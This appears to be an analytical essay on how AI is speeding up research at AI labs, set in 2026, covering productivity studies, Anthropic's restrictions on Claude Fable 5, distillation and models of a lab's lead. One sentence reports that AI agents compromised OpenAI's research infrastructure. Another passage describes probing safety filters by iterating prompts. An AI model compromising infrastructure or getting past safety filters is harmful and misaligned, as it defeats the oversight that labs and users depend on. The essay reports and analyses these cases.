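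Agents also succeed more often than they did in January, but among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### From more code to more research

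Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research Anthropic's staff could be doing if they write eight times as much code. The simplest version of the calculation divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking and discussing results:

increase in a researcher's output = M^β

M is the increase in code, and β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If M is 8 and β was half, output increases by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. This assumes that AI helps only with coding.

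The result depends little on how easily coding can replace other work. If researchers need the two in fairly fixed proportions, they have little use for extra code, so they will spend less time coding and more on other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times faster. If coding can easily replace other work, they will spend most of the day coding, and a speedup of about five times is enough. The researcher's total output rises by between 2.75x and 2.9x in both cases.

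The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4x, and the gain in a researcher's output to around 2x. Researchers may also write code of little use because it has become so easy. METR staff, for example, have built tools that nobody would have written by hand, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5x but notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

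Progress speeds up less than researchers do, because they need chips to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speedup of research = (increase in labour)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

With the same amount of compute, researchers who get 2.5 times as much done speed up research by about 1.7 times. They would have to get 3.5 times as much done to double its speed. So the amount of code could grow eightfold while the pace of progress less than doubles. According to Kwa, Anthropic similarly put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and said the effect came mainly from engineering.

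### How people judge their own speed

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with it. Models have improved a lot since then, and METR has tried several ways to measure the effect again.

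| METR's evidence | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Trial from August 2025, returning developers | 10 developers | Tasks took 18% less time |
| Trial from August 2025, new developers | 47 developers | Tasks took 4% less time |
| Records of Claude Code use, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5x to 13x faster on those tasks |
| Survey, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3x faster, with 1.4x to 2x the value |

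The second trial probably understates the benefit. METR (2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Its margins of error are also wide, so neither group's result rules out a small slowdown.

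The Claude Code records probably overstate the benefit. METR (2026) used a model to estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then compared this with the time staff spent. But people use an agent where they expect it to help, and sometimes on work they would otherwise skip. When one staff member reviewed eight pieces of finished code, about 47% of the estimated time without AI was for work that person would not otherwise have done. METR treats the measured time savings as a loose upper limit on the real gain in productivity.

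To separate speed from value, METR (2026) asked survey respondents how much faster they worked and, in three ways, how much more valuable their work was. Someone who builds an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has saved a lot of time, but the chart may not make the project any better. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10x or more. METR could check the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both overstated the gain.

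Anthropic's staff may have made the same mistake in estimating 4x, even though the poll asked about projects they would have worked on anyway. If the ratio between speed and value in METR's survey applied to them, working four times as fast would produce about 1.9 to 2.7 times as much value. That is close to Kwa's estimate, though both are rough. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they may be better able to judge what the work is worth.

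### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

Measuring whether progress itself has sped up requires comparing how fast models improve now with how fast they improved before. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in an 11-week study between August and October 2026. Its researchers saw internal results for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous rate. It also reports confidence that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. A tentative estimate attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the previous rate.

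The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4x when they include other labs' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

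Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it when progress runs at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold. In August, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By November, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

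Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. The conclusion depends on METR's central estimate, and an increase of 1.4x would fall well short.

Cotra also works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Suppose more chips and better methods each used to contribute half of the growth in effective compute. If growth from chips stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If methods contributed more than half, the required speedup is somewhat lower, and Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x.

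Developing better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, so a 2x to 3x speedup requires 4x to 9x as much labour. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10x. That is close to the 12x that some Anthropic staff have informally reported for the company's internal models.

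In Kwa's calculation, a doubling takes only a 3.5x increase in labour. The difference comes largely from the allowance for harder problems and from Cotra's first step, in which all the extra progress comes from better methods while training compute keeps growing at the same rate. Both calculations assume a simple relationship between people and chips that nobody has tested inside a leading lab. METR's estimate of the pace is therefore better evidence than any estimate of how much faster the researchers work.

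### Review, judgement and compute

Amdahl's law applies to research, so the steps that don't get faster limit the overall speedup. At Anthropic, code review has already become a bottleneck. A team that spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to review eight times as much code with the same care.

Anthropic has responded by having Claude check every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When the company tested this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Code quality also matters, because people take longer to review code that is hard to follow. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

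OpenAI's researchers used to wait for a colleague's help when an experiment would not run. Agents now handle much of this troubleshooting. Posts to one of the main help channels have fallen, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions, so the engineers who ran them can spend that time improving the systems.

Both companies say that people still choose what to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic says Claude has large gaps in its ability to choose goals. Its staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which makes good judgement in choosing among them more valuable. Anthropic now credits Claude with leading about a quarter of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Yet it rated Mythos 5.1, a later model than Mythos Preview, as well below its human researchers and engineers in capability.

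It is less clear how long judgement will hold progress back. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from small steps, in which people make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude is already good at much of this work. If so, research can speed up a lot before Claude learns to choose good problems. According to Lorica, METR found nothing obvious that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

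Adding agents does not add chips, and the agents use chips themselves. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other limits ease. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and in the following week the compute researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Use by other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

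Safety problems with the agents may also come to limit research speed. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident labs are that they can monitor their models.

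### How much of this concerns training code and data

Only a small part of Anthropic's evidence is about training. Its counts of merged code cover the whole company, including the software that serves customers. The 52x test uses training code, but for a small model. The clearest example from real training work began when a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs, traced the crashes to one obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, instead of the two or three days Anthropic would normally expect.

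OpenAI's figures are more relevant because they cover only its research organisation, and much of its agents' work involves infrastructure code and monitoring runs. But that organisation also includes managers and support staff, and the figures do not separate pretraining from other research.

Both companies report even less about training data. OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a list from Epoch AI that includes building datasets, but OpenAI does not mention datasets among the kinds of work that grew most. Anthropic gives no example of Claude cleaning or writing training text. Neither company gives a figure like Google's 1% for how much its models have reduced the cost of its training runs.

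### Better measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The authors, most of them from the research organisation GovAI, recommend using several together because each one can mislead. These five bear most directly on the pace of research:

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
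|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | How fast methods and data improve | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff estimates of their gains, by type of task | Which work AI helps most | People misjudge their own speed |
| Researchers' time, by activity | Whether they have moved from writing code to directing and checking agents | Time spent does not measure quality |
| Share of compute for each use | Whether more goes to running agents inside the company | Companies would need a way to classify each use |
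| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing labour | Also rises when chips become more expensive |

The first metric comes closest to measuring progress, because it amounts to a lab's combined compute multiplier for the year. Measuring it accurately may require training extra models that the lab will never sell. It also doesn't show how good the best model can become, because reaching an old score can take less compute while the highest score stays the same.

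Records of how researchers spend their time would help settle the disagreement about what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code means. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If Anthropic published how much time they spend coding now, others could work out how much faster the coding has become. The company could collect this data with software that categorizes what is on researchers' screens, though staff may object to the tracking.

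Publishing some of these figures would reveal a company's plans. A breakdown of compute, for example, could show rivals which methods a lab is prioritizing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report such figures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry averages made public. Averages would show whether AI research as a whole is speeding up, but not whether one lab is pulling away from the others.

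## Keeping rivals from using a leading model

If Claude speeds up research at Anthropic, it could do the same for a rival that pays to use it. In June 2026, Anthropic began limiting how much its best public model helps people build competing models. Leading labs also try to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Both measures protect a lead only if rivals can't get similar help elsewhere.

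### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first publicly available model in the company's strongest class, Mythos, on 9 June 2026. The company said in its launch announcement that automatic filters would screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer those requests instead, and the user would see a notice.

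Anthropic disclosed a fourth restriction only in Fable's system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable would still answer requests about "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. The examples were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure (the software that lets many chips train one model) and accelerator design. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

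The company said it could weaken the answers by changing the prompt before the model read it, using steering vectors to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of extra parameters trained to change the model's behaviour. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they accounted for 0.1% of traffic, that share would be 30%, though it would be smaller if they used Claude more than most customers do.

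Researchers objected within hours. The next day, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Under the new version, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests in Anthropic's apps, with a notice. Flagged API requests get a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a switch to another model.

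In a statement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it had hidden the limit because users can probe visible filters, so these take time to make robust. With a hidden filter, it said, it could aim more narrowly and release the model sooner.

The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) describes how such probing works. An attacker's program tries many versions of a prompt and builds on the ones that get past the filter, much as AlphaEvolve builds on edits that score well. The program can detect a failed attempt from a visible refusal, but gets very little information from a slightly worse answer. But the essay asks why, if hiding works better, Anthropic did not hide its filters for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more serious.

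The visible filter catches more innocent requests. One reader of the essay reported that they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Fable switched to Opus 4.8.

### What applies to newer models

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The introduction to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology, but the limit on building leading models still applies. Anthropic describes the current rules for Fable in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and those for two cheaper models in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

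| Model | Flagged requests about building leading models | Attempts at distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch | Weakened without notice | Passed to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 after the June revision | Passed to Opus 4.8 | Passed to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Passed to Opus 5 | Refused |
| Opus 5.5 | Passed to Opus 5 | Refused |
| Opus 5 | No such filter | Refused |

Since June, Anthropic has dropped pretraining pipelines from its examples and added kernels for "certain non-standard chips". It still lists distributed training and accelerator design. Because these are only examples, Fable 5.2 may still redirect requests about pretraining. Anthropic does not define a non-standard chip. Someone tuning a kernel for a common Nvidia GPU can presumably still use Fable, while an engineer working on a private chip such as Meta's MTIA might not be able to.

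Anthropic acknowledges in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the filter. The company charges customers for these refusals even when the model produces no output, which makes it more expensive to probe the filter thousands of times. Anthropic says false positives in this category were low as of September 2026.

### Terms against building competitors

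The filter enforces a rule that Anthropic already had. Its consumer terms forbid using Claude to "develop any products or services that compete with our Services", including by training AI models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls this ban absurdly broad because it could cover almost any AI research. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict the development of competing models.

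OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to build competitors, according to Reuters. In 2025, Google's Gemini API terms similarly banned developing competing models. Anthropic calls such bans standard across the industry, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

These terms are hard to enforce. A request to speed up a matrix multiplication looks the same whether the kernel is for a weather model or a rival to Claude. A customer can also use the model through an account that doesn't identify the company they work for. Large rivals are often customers too. Meta, for example, used Claude and GPT-5 in its kernel-writing system, though mainly to improve its ads models.

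### Arguments over the Fable limit

Anthropic says it worries about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is uncertain how serious this risk is. It also argues that terms of use alone restrain only the companies that respect them, so a filter avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break them.

As another reason, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic does not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. This would explain why the current rules single out kernels for unusual chips. A developer that can't buy the best Nvidia chips has to get more out of weaker ones, and good kernels are one way to do that.

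The limit also protects Anthropic's business. In its November video for investors, the company called compute multipliers a "hard to replicate" advantage and predicted that Claude would eventually discover them by itself. A rival could use the same model to look for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it is legitimate for Anthropic to want to keep competitors from using the model this way, even if the motive is partly commercial. But he considers hiding the limit a serious mistake.

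Many critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Users could not report false positives they could not see, and Anthropic could have widened the limit without anyone noticing. AI safety researchers were among those affected, because they often train and modify models themselves. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that several said they could not tell whether their work would trigger the limit, so they hesitated to use Fable at all. The visible notice largely resolves this objection.

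Some critics object to the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows science.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, made the most direct argument about power, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *4 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*. Howard argues that a lab that wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The most advanced model would then stop improving while others caught up. Anthropic has done the reverse, so the frontier keeps moving and the imbalance of power grows. Howard himself does not want to slow this research and would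 rather open it to everyone.

Howard's rule would stop the frontier from advancing only until another lab caught up. That lab could then move ahead, but once ahead, it would have to stop using its own best model. The rule would also make the model available to the less careful developers Anthropic is worried about. Howard's point about the imbalance still holds, though, because a research tool that only the leader can use will help it extend its lead.

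How much a lab gains by keeping its model from rivals depends on what they can use instead. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI speeds up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times. That estimate compares using AI with not using it, but a rival denied access to Fable can still use other models. If the best of those sped up the rival's research by 1.7 times, AI would give Anthropic an advantage of about 12% (1.9 divided by 1.7 is about 1.12). If the best alternative gave only a 1.2x speedup, the advantage would be about 58%.

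### How distillation works

Distillation takes a different route. The rival does not need the stronger model to help with its research, only to answer questions that its own model can learn from. In the original form of the method, the developer can see the probability that the stronger model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. It trains the weaker model (the student) to reduce this loss:

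loss = −Σ p(teacher) × log p(student)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and the loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher assigns 70% to "because" and 20% to "since", the student learns that both words fit and that "because" is more likely.

A developer that rents a closed model usually sees only the finished text, so it works with that:

1. It collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks.
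2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, using tests or another model as the judge.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as in pretraining.

Developers often distil models legitimately. Hugging Face did so when it trained the FineWeb-Edu classifier on Llama's grades. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in a US maths competition, not far below R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size with reinforcement learning, it solved 47.0%.

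The data for such training is cheap. If 800,000 answers average 5,000 tokens each, the 4 billion tokens would cost $160,000 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. A trillion tokens for pretraining would cost $40 million, nearly 15 times the cost of training Olmo 3. Small free models also seem to rewrite web pages about as well as expensive ones. Distilling an expensive model therefore makes most sense in post-training.

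### What a copy leaves out

The teacher's answers show only how it handles the prompts it received, so a student trained on them may do poorly on kinds of problems the prompts left out. The answers do not contain the teacher's parameters, the kernels that trained it, the software that keeps its cluster running or the pipeline that filtered its data. A follower has to build or borrow the kernels, software and pipeline, and it still has to pretrain a student good enough to learn from the answers.

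If Google makes Gemini's training 1% cheaper, a rival that copies Gemini's answers gets none of that saving. But if Google spends the saving on a better model, the rival gets some of the improvement by copying its answers.

A distilled model can also help its developer write new kernels. Kernel-Smith's developers trained it to write fast kernels partly on Gemini's search steps, without seeing any of the kernels Google uses in its own data centres.

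Labs try to hide the most useful material, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic offers customers a summary of this reasoning and refuses requests for the full text. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who recently led work on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumes that reasoning is especially effective for training other models. He guesses that reasoning models are so prone to revealing it that stopping them completely would make them much less capable.

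Hiding a model's reasoning also leaves much of its other output visible. Customers can still ask Claude to explain an answer. When Claude works as an agent on a customer's computer, the customer's software has to run Claude's commands, so it can record all of them. A rival can train its own model on the recorded commands and their results.

Delaying a release is a more reliable defence, because nobody outside a lab can copy a model they cannot use. Lambert estimates that Anthropic finished training the model behind Fable 5 more than two months before the public could use it. After the release, a rival still needs time to collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, and by then Anthropic may be using a better one.

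### The dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but using it to build a competitor can breach the model seller's terms.

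Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). They are right that it is common, including among American developers, but that does not settle whether a company may ignore a seller's terms or use false accounts to get answers it has agreed not to train on.

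Reuters's sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. One US official said Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer, since American officials are making a case against the Chinese companies and people close to those companies have reason to stress the companies' own work.

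The developers' technical reports fit the second account better, since DeepSeek and Moonshot both describe their own methods for producing training data. But a company accused of breaking a rival's terms is unlikely to disclose any copying in a technical report, so these reports cannot show how much took place. Lambert thinks Anthropic has published too few facts for outsiders to fully believe its distillation accusations.

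A better test would be to train the same base model twice, once with answers from a leading American model and once without, and compare the results. The Chinese companies could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the outcome.

### How far the restrictions can hold

Despite the limit on Fable, a rival still has strong alternatives, including one from Anthropic. Anthropic now sends flagged requests to Opus 5, which has no such filter. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were the two strongest models in Prime Intellect's test of how well models run experiments, so the switch may make little difference to a rival doing that kind of work.

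Rivals can also go to another lab, such as OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra did best on D2K-Bench. Each lab that restricts its models gives the others more customers. A limit would work only if every leading lab adopted it, and each would have a commercial reason to abandon it. Even then, followers could use open-weight models, with somewhat worse results on the hardest kernels.

Governments can restrict every customer's access to a model at once. In June 2026, US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards, which was separate from the limit on AI development. The model returned on 1 July with a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). A follower that relies on one rented model can therefore lose it at short notice, so it has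 a reason to keep an open-weight model ready.

Distillation is harder to stop than direct help with research. A rival using a model to help build a training cluster needs long sessions full of revealing code, and Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files. Distillation can use ordinary questions spread over thousands of accounts, and a lab couldn't block them all without also blocking paying customers who ask the same things.

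A ban on distillation also has to stop every developer, because copies can spread. If one developer trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes it, others can download that model and train on its answers without dealing with Anthropic. Each copy may lose some of the original's ability, but Anthropic can't block or monitor its use.

Restrictions also have drawbacks for the lab that imposes them. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust Fable in his own field, model building, and that the episode had united his colleagues behind open alternatives. If more developers respond by improving models that anyone can download, Anthropic's limit will become easier to avoid.

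## When a lead would grow and when it would shrink

Whether a saving widens a lab's lead depends on what share of the lab's costs it affects, whether finding it required the best model, and how easily other labs can copy it.

| Case | What a program could score quickly | Reported gain | Share of cost affected | Was the best model needed? | Can others copy the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on a Gemini kernel | Speed on real chips | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | About 5% of training time, by estimate | Stronger models helped | The method, yes; the tile rule suits Google's chips |
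| Codex on Jalapeño | Correctness and speed | Selected blocks 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast | Not disclosed | A larger internal version did part of the work | The method only |
| Claude on AMD chips | Not disclosed | Three days instead of months | Not disclosed | Mythos Preview did the work; no comparison with weaker models | Probably, as AMD's software is public |
| KernelEvolve at Meta | Correctness and speed | One ads model trains over 25% faster | Not disclosed | Unclear; Meta used rented models and its own | The method, yes; the kernels suit Meta's data sizes |
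| FineWeb-Edu's filter | Nothing; the team trained test models | Nearly 8x less training on one exam | All of pretraining | No, Llama 3 70B was enough | Yes, the data is free |
| Rewriting web pages | Nothing; teams trained test models | Up to 7.7x less training, against an easy baseline | Much of pretraining | No, a model with 1 billion parameters was enough | Yes |
| DeepSeek's tasks for agents | Whether an answer passes a check | Not measured separately | Reinforcement learning, which cost over 10% as much as pretraining | Probably helps with hard tasks | The method, yes |

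The kernel searches had fast tests and produced large speedups, but these affected a small or undisclosed share of the cost. Filtering and rewriting data affect a far larger share, but small free models do both well and anyone can download the results. No case combines a large share of the cost, a clear need for the best model and a result that rivals can't copy. Writing tasks for reinforcement learning comes closest, because a stronger model can use harder tasks.

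A lab can widen its lead through many small gains, without a single decisive one, if it finds them faster than followers catch up.

### A simple model of a lead

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. It tracks G, the leader's advantage measured in doublings of efficiency. The leader needs half as much compute as a follower to train an equally good model when G is 1, and a quarter as much when G is 2.

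yearly change in G = s + (b − d) × G

- s is the push from greater compute. A lab with more chips can run more experiments and so finds more improvements.
- b is the extra progress that a better model brings, for each doubling of the lead.
- d is the rate at which advances spread to followers through papers, public tools and people who change jobs.

Suppose s is 1, b is 0.2 and d is 1, and the two sides start level. The leader gains one doubling in the first year. In the second it gains another from its extra compute and 0.2 from its better model, but followers catch up by 1, so the lead grows only to 1.2. It soon settles at the size where gains and losses cancel out:

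G = s / (d − b) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 doublings, or about 2.4 times

If the leader had started three doublings ahead, its lead would have fallen to 1.6 doublings after a year and then gradually to 1.25. So a lead can shrink even while the leader improves quickly, if the lead is larger than s, b and d can sustain.

If b is at least as large as d, the lead never settles at a fixed size. In the table, s and d stay at 1 and only b changes.

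| b | Lead after 2 years | Lead after 5 years | Final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3x | 2.4x | 2.4x |
| 0.6 | 3.0x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| 0.9 | 3.7x | 17x | 1,024x |
| 1.2 | 4.6x | 174x | No limit |

After two years, the largest of these leads is only twice the smallest, so a short record of a lab's lead is a poor guide to its eventual size.

The value of b depends heavily on which models followers can use. Suppose a follower's methods improve threefold a year, or about 1.6 doublings. If the follower can rent a model nearly as useful as the leader's, the leader might improve only 12% faster than the follower and extend its lead by 0.2 doublings a year. If the follower has a much weaker model, the leader might improve 58% faster and extend its lead by 0.9 doublings a year. For a leader one doubling ahead, b would be 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

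A lab lowers b when it sells access to its best model, because followers then get much of the same help. Keeping the model private raises b. Distillation also lowers b, by giving followers better models of their own.

At real labs, s and b would not stay constant. The leader can spend its revenue on more chips, which raises s, and b may rise as AI models take on more research. The model also has only one leader, whereas several leading labs compete and can overtake one another.

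### Anthropic's claims to investors

In the November video that Willison transcribed, Anthropic's Tom Brown told investors that compute multipliers "stack" and give the company an advantage that is "hard to replicate". He also said that Claude will eventually discover multipliers by itself, so their number will grow "faster and faster".

Stacking alone does not widen a lead. Ten improvements of 1.1x each multiply to 2.6x for any lab that has them all. If a follower has copied eight of the ten, the leader is ahead by the other two, or 1.21x. Brown may mean something stronger, since he also says each new multiplier has a positive effect on those before it. For example, better data could make a new model design more valuable. The video contains no example of this, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found the opposite for some combinations.

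"Hard to replicate" is a claim that d is low. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report to avoid helping other developers, which is some evidence that its methods are valuable. But keeping a method secret protects it only if rivals could use it once they knew it. Anthropic could more safely describe an advantage that came purely from years of practice. Much of its lead in methods may therefore last only until its secrets get out or others make the same discoveries.

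Brown's prediction about Claude concerns b. If Claude finds multipliers by itself, a better Claude finds more of them, and b could overtake d. Anthropic is more cautious in *When AI builds itself*, where it says recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" and depends on having enough compute.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, describes recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", as the core of the business plan. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

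This is in tension with the video, because if rivals really could not replicate Anthropic's multipliers, the company could stay ahead without closing the loop. Anthropic may expect its current methods to spread, and so need b to rise to keep a lead. It may also fear that a rival will close the loop first. But investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which gives companies reason to list such dangers generously, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe.

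Recent events suggest that a lead over other top labs can disappear quickly. Anthropic released the first public model of its strongest class in June 2026, but Mowshowitz writes that the company struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked several of its models and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. Customers' preferences are a rough guide to model quality and a poor guide to training efficiency, so Anthropic may have kept its lead in multipliers while struggling in the market.

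### RAND's model of a permanent lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models a similar contest between two economies, such as rival groups of countries. It assumes that AI can already do all the work people do. It defines an economic lead as decisive if the lead reinforces itself, so that the follower can no longer catch up soon enough to matter.

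The model tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, how much computing hardware they have, and how much other capital they own. Together these determine the gap in income. The equation for the technology gap closely resembles the one above:

yearly change in technology gap = φ + λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

λ plays the part of b − d. If better AI helps its owner improve it further, λ can be positive, and if knowledge spreads quickly, λ is negative. φ resembles s, but it is a temporary head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. When the feedback is weak, a lead in Sytsma's model therefore shrinks to nothing, whereas in the simple model a permanent compute advantage keeps the lead above zero.

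The last term, β, measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely. Wider use improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. This loop can widen a lead even when λ is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow when

β × ρ > λ × λ′

where ρ is how strongly better technology increases use, and λ′ is the rate at which a lead in use would fade by itself. In one of Sytsma's examples, leads in technology and use would each fade by about 20% a year, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side 0.04, so the lead grows. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both leads fade by about 25% a year. The left side is now 0.005 and the right side 0.0625, so the lead shrinks.

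A shortage of hardware slows the loop, because an economy cannot use AI without chips to run it. But the shortage can also help the leading economy stay ahead, because that economy has more income to spend on chips and can then use more AI, learn more and earn more. The same could happen between labs if the one with the better model earns more revenue and spends it on computing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen settings, each covering 20 years. The gaps tended to close in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but barely changed the share of runs in which the gaps closed. With fast investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year head start.

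These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ. Sytsma drew λ uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, which made the technology gap self-reinforcing in 62.5% of draws, or about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Of those runs, 1,942 (78%) reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the other 1,500 or so. The results show how much the outcome depends on λ, but they do not give the probability that a real lead would become permanent.

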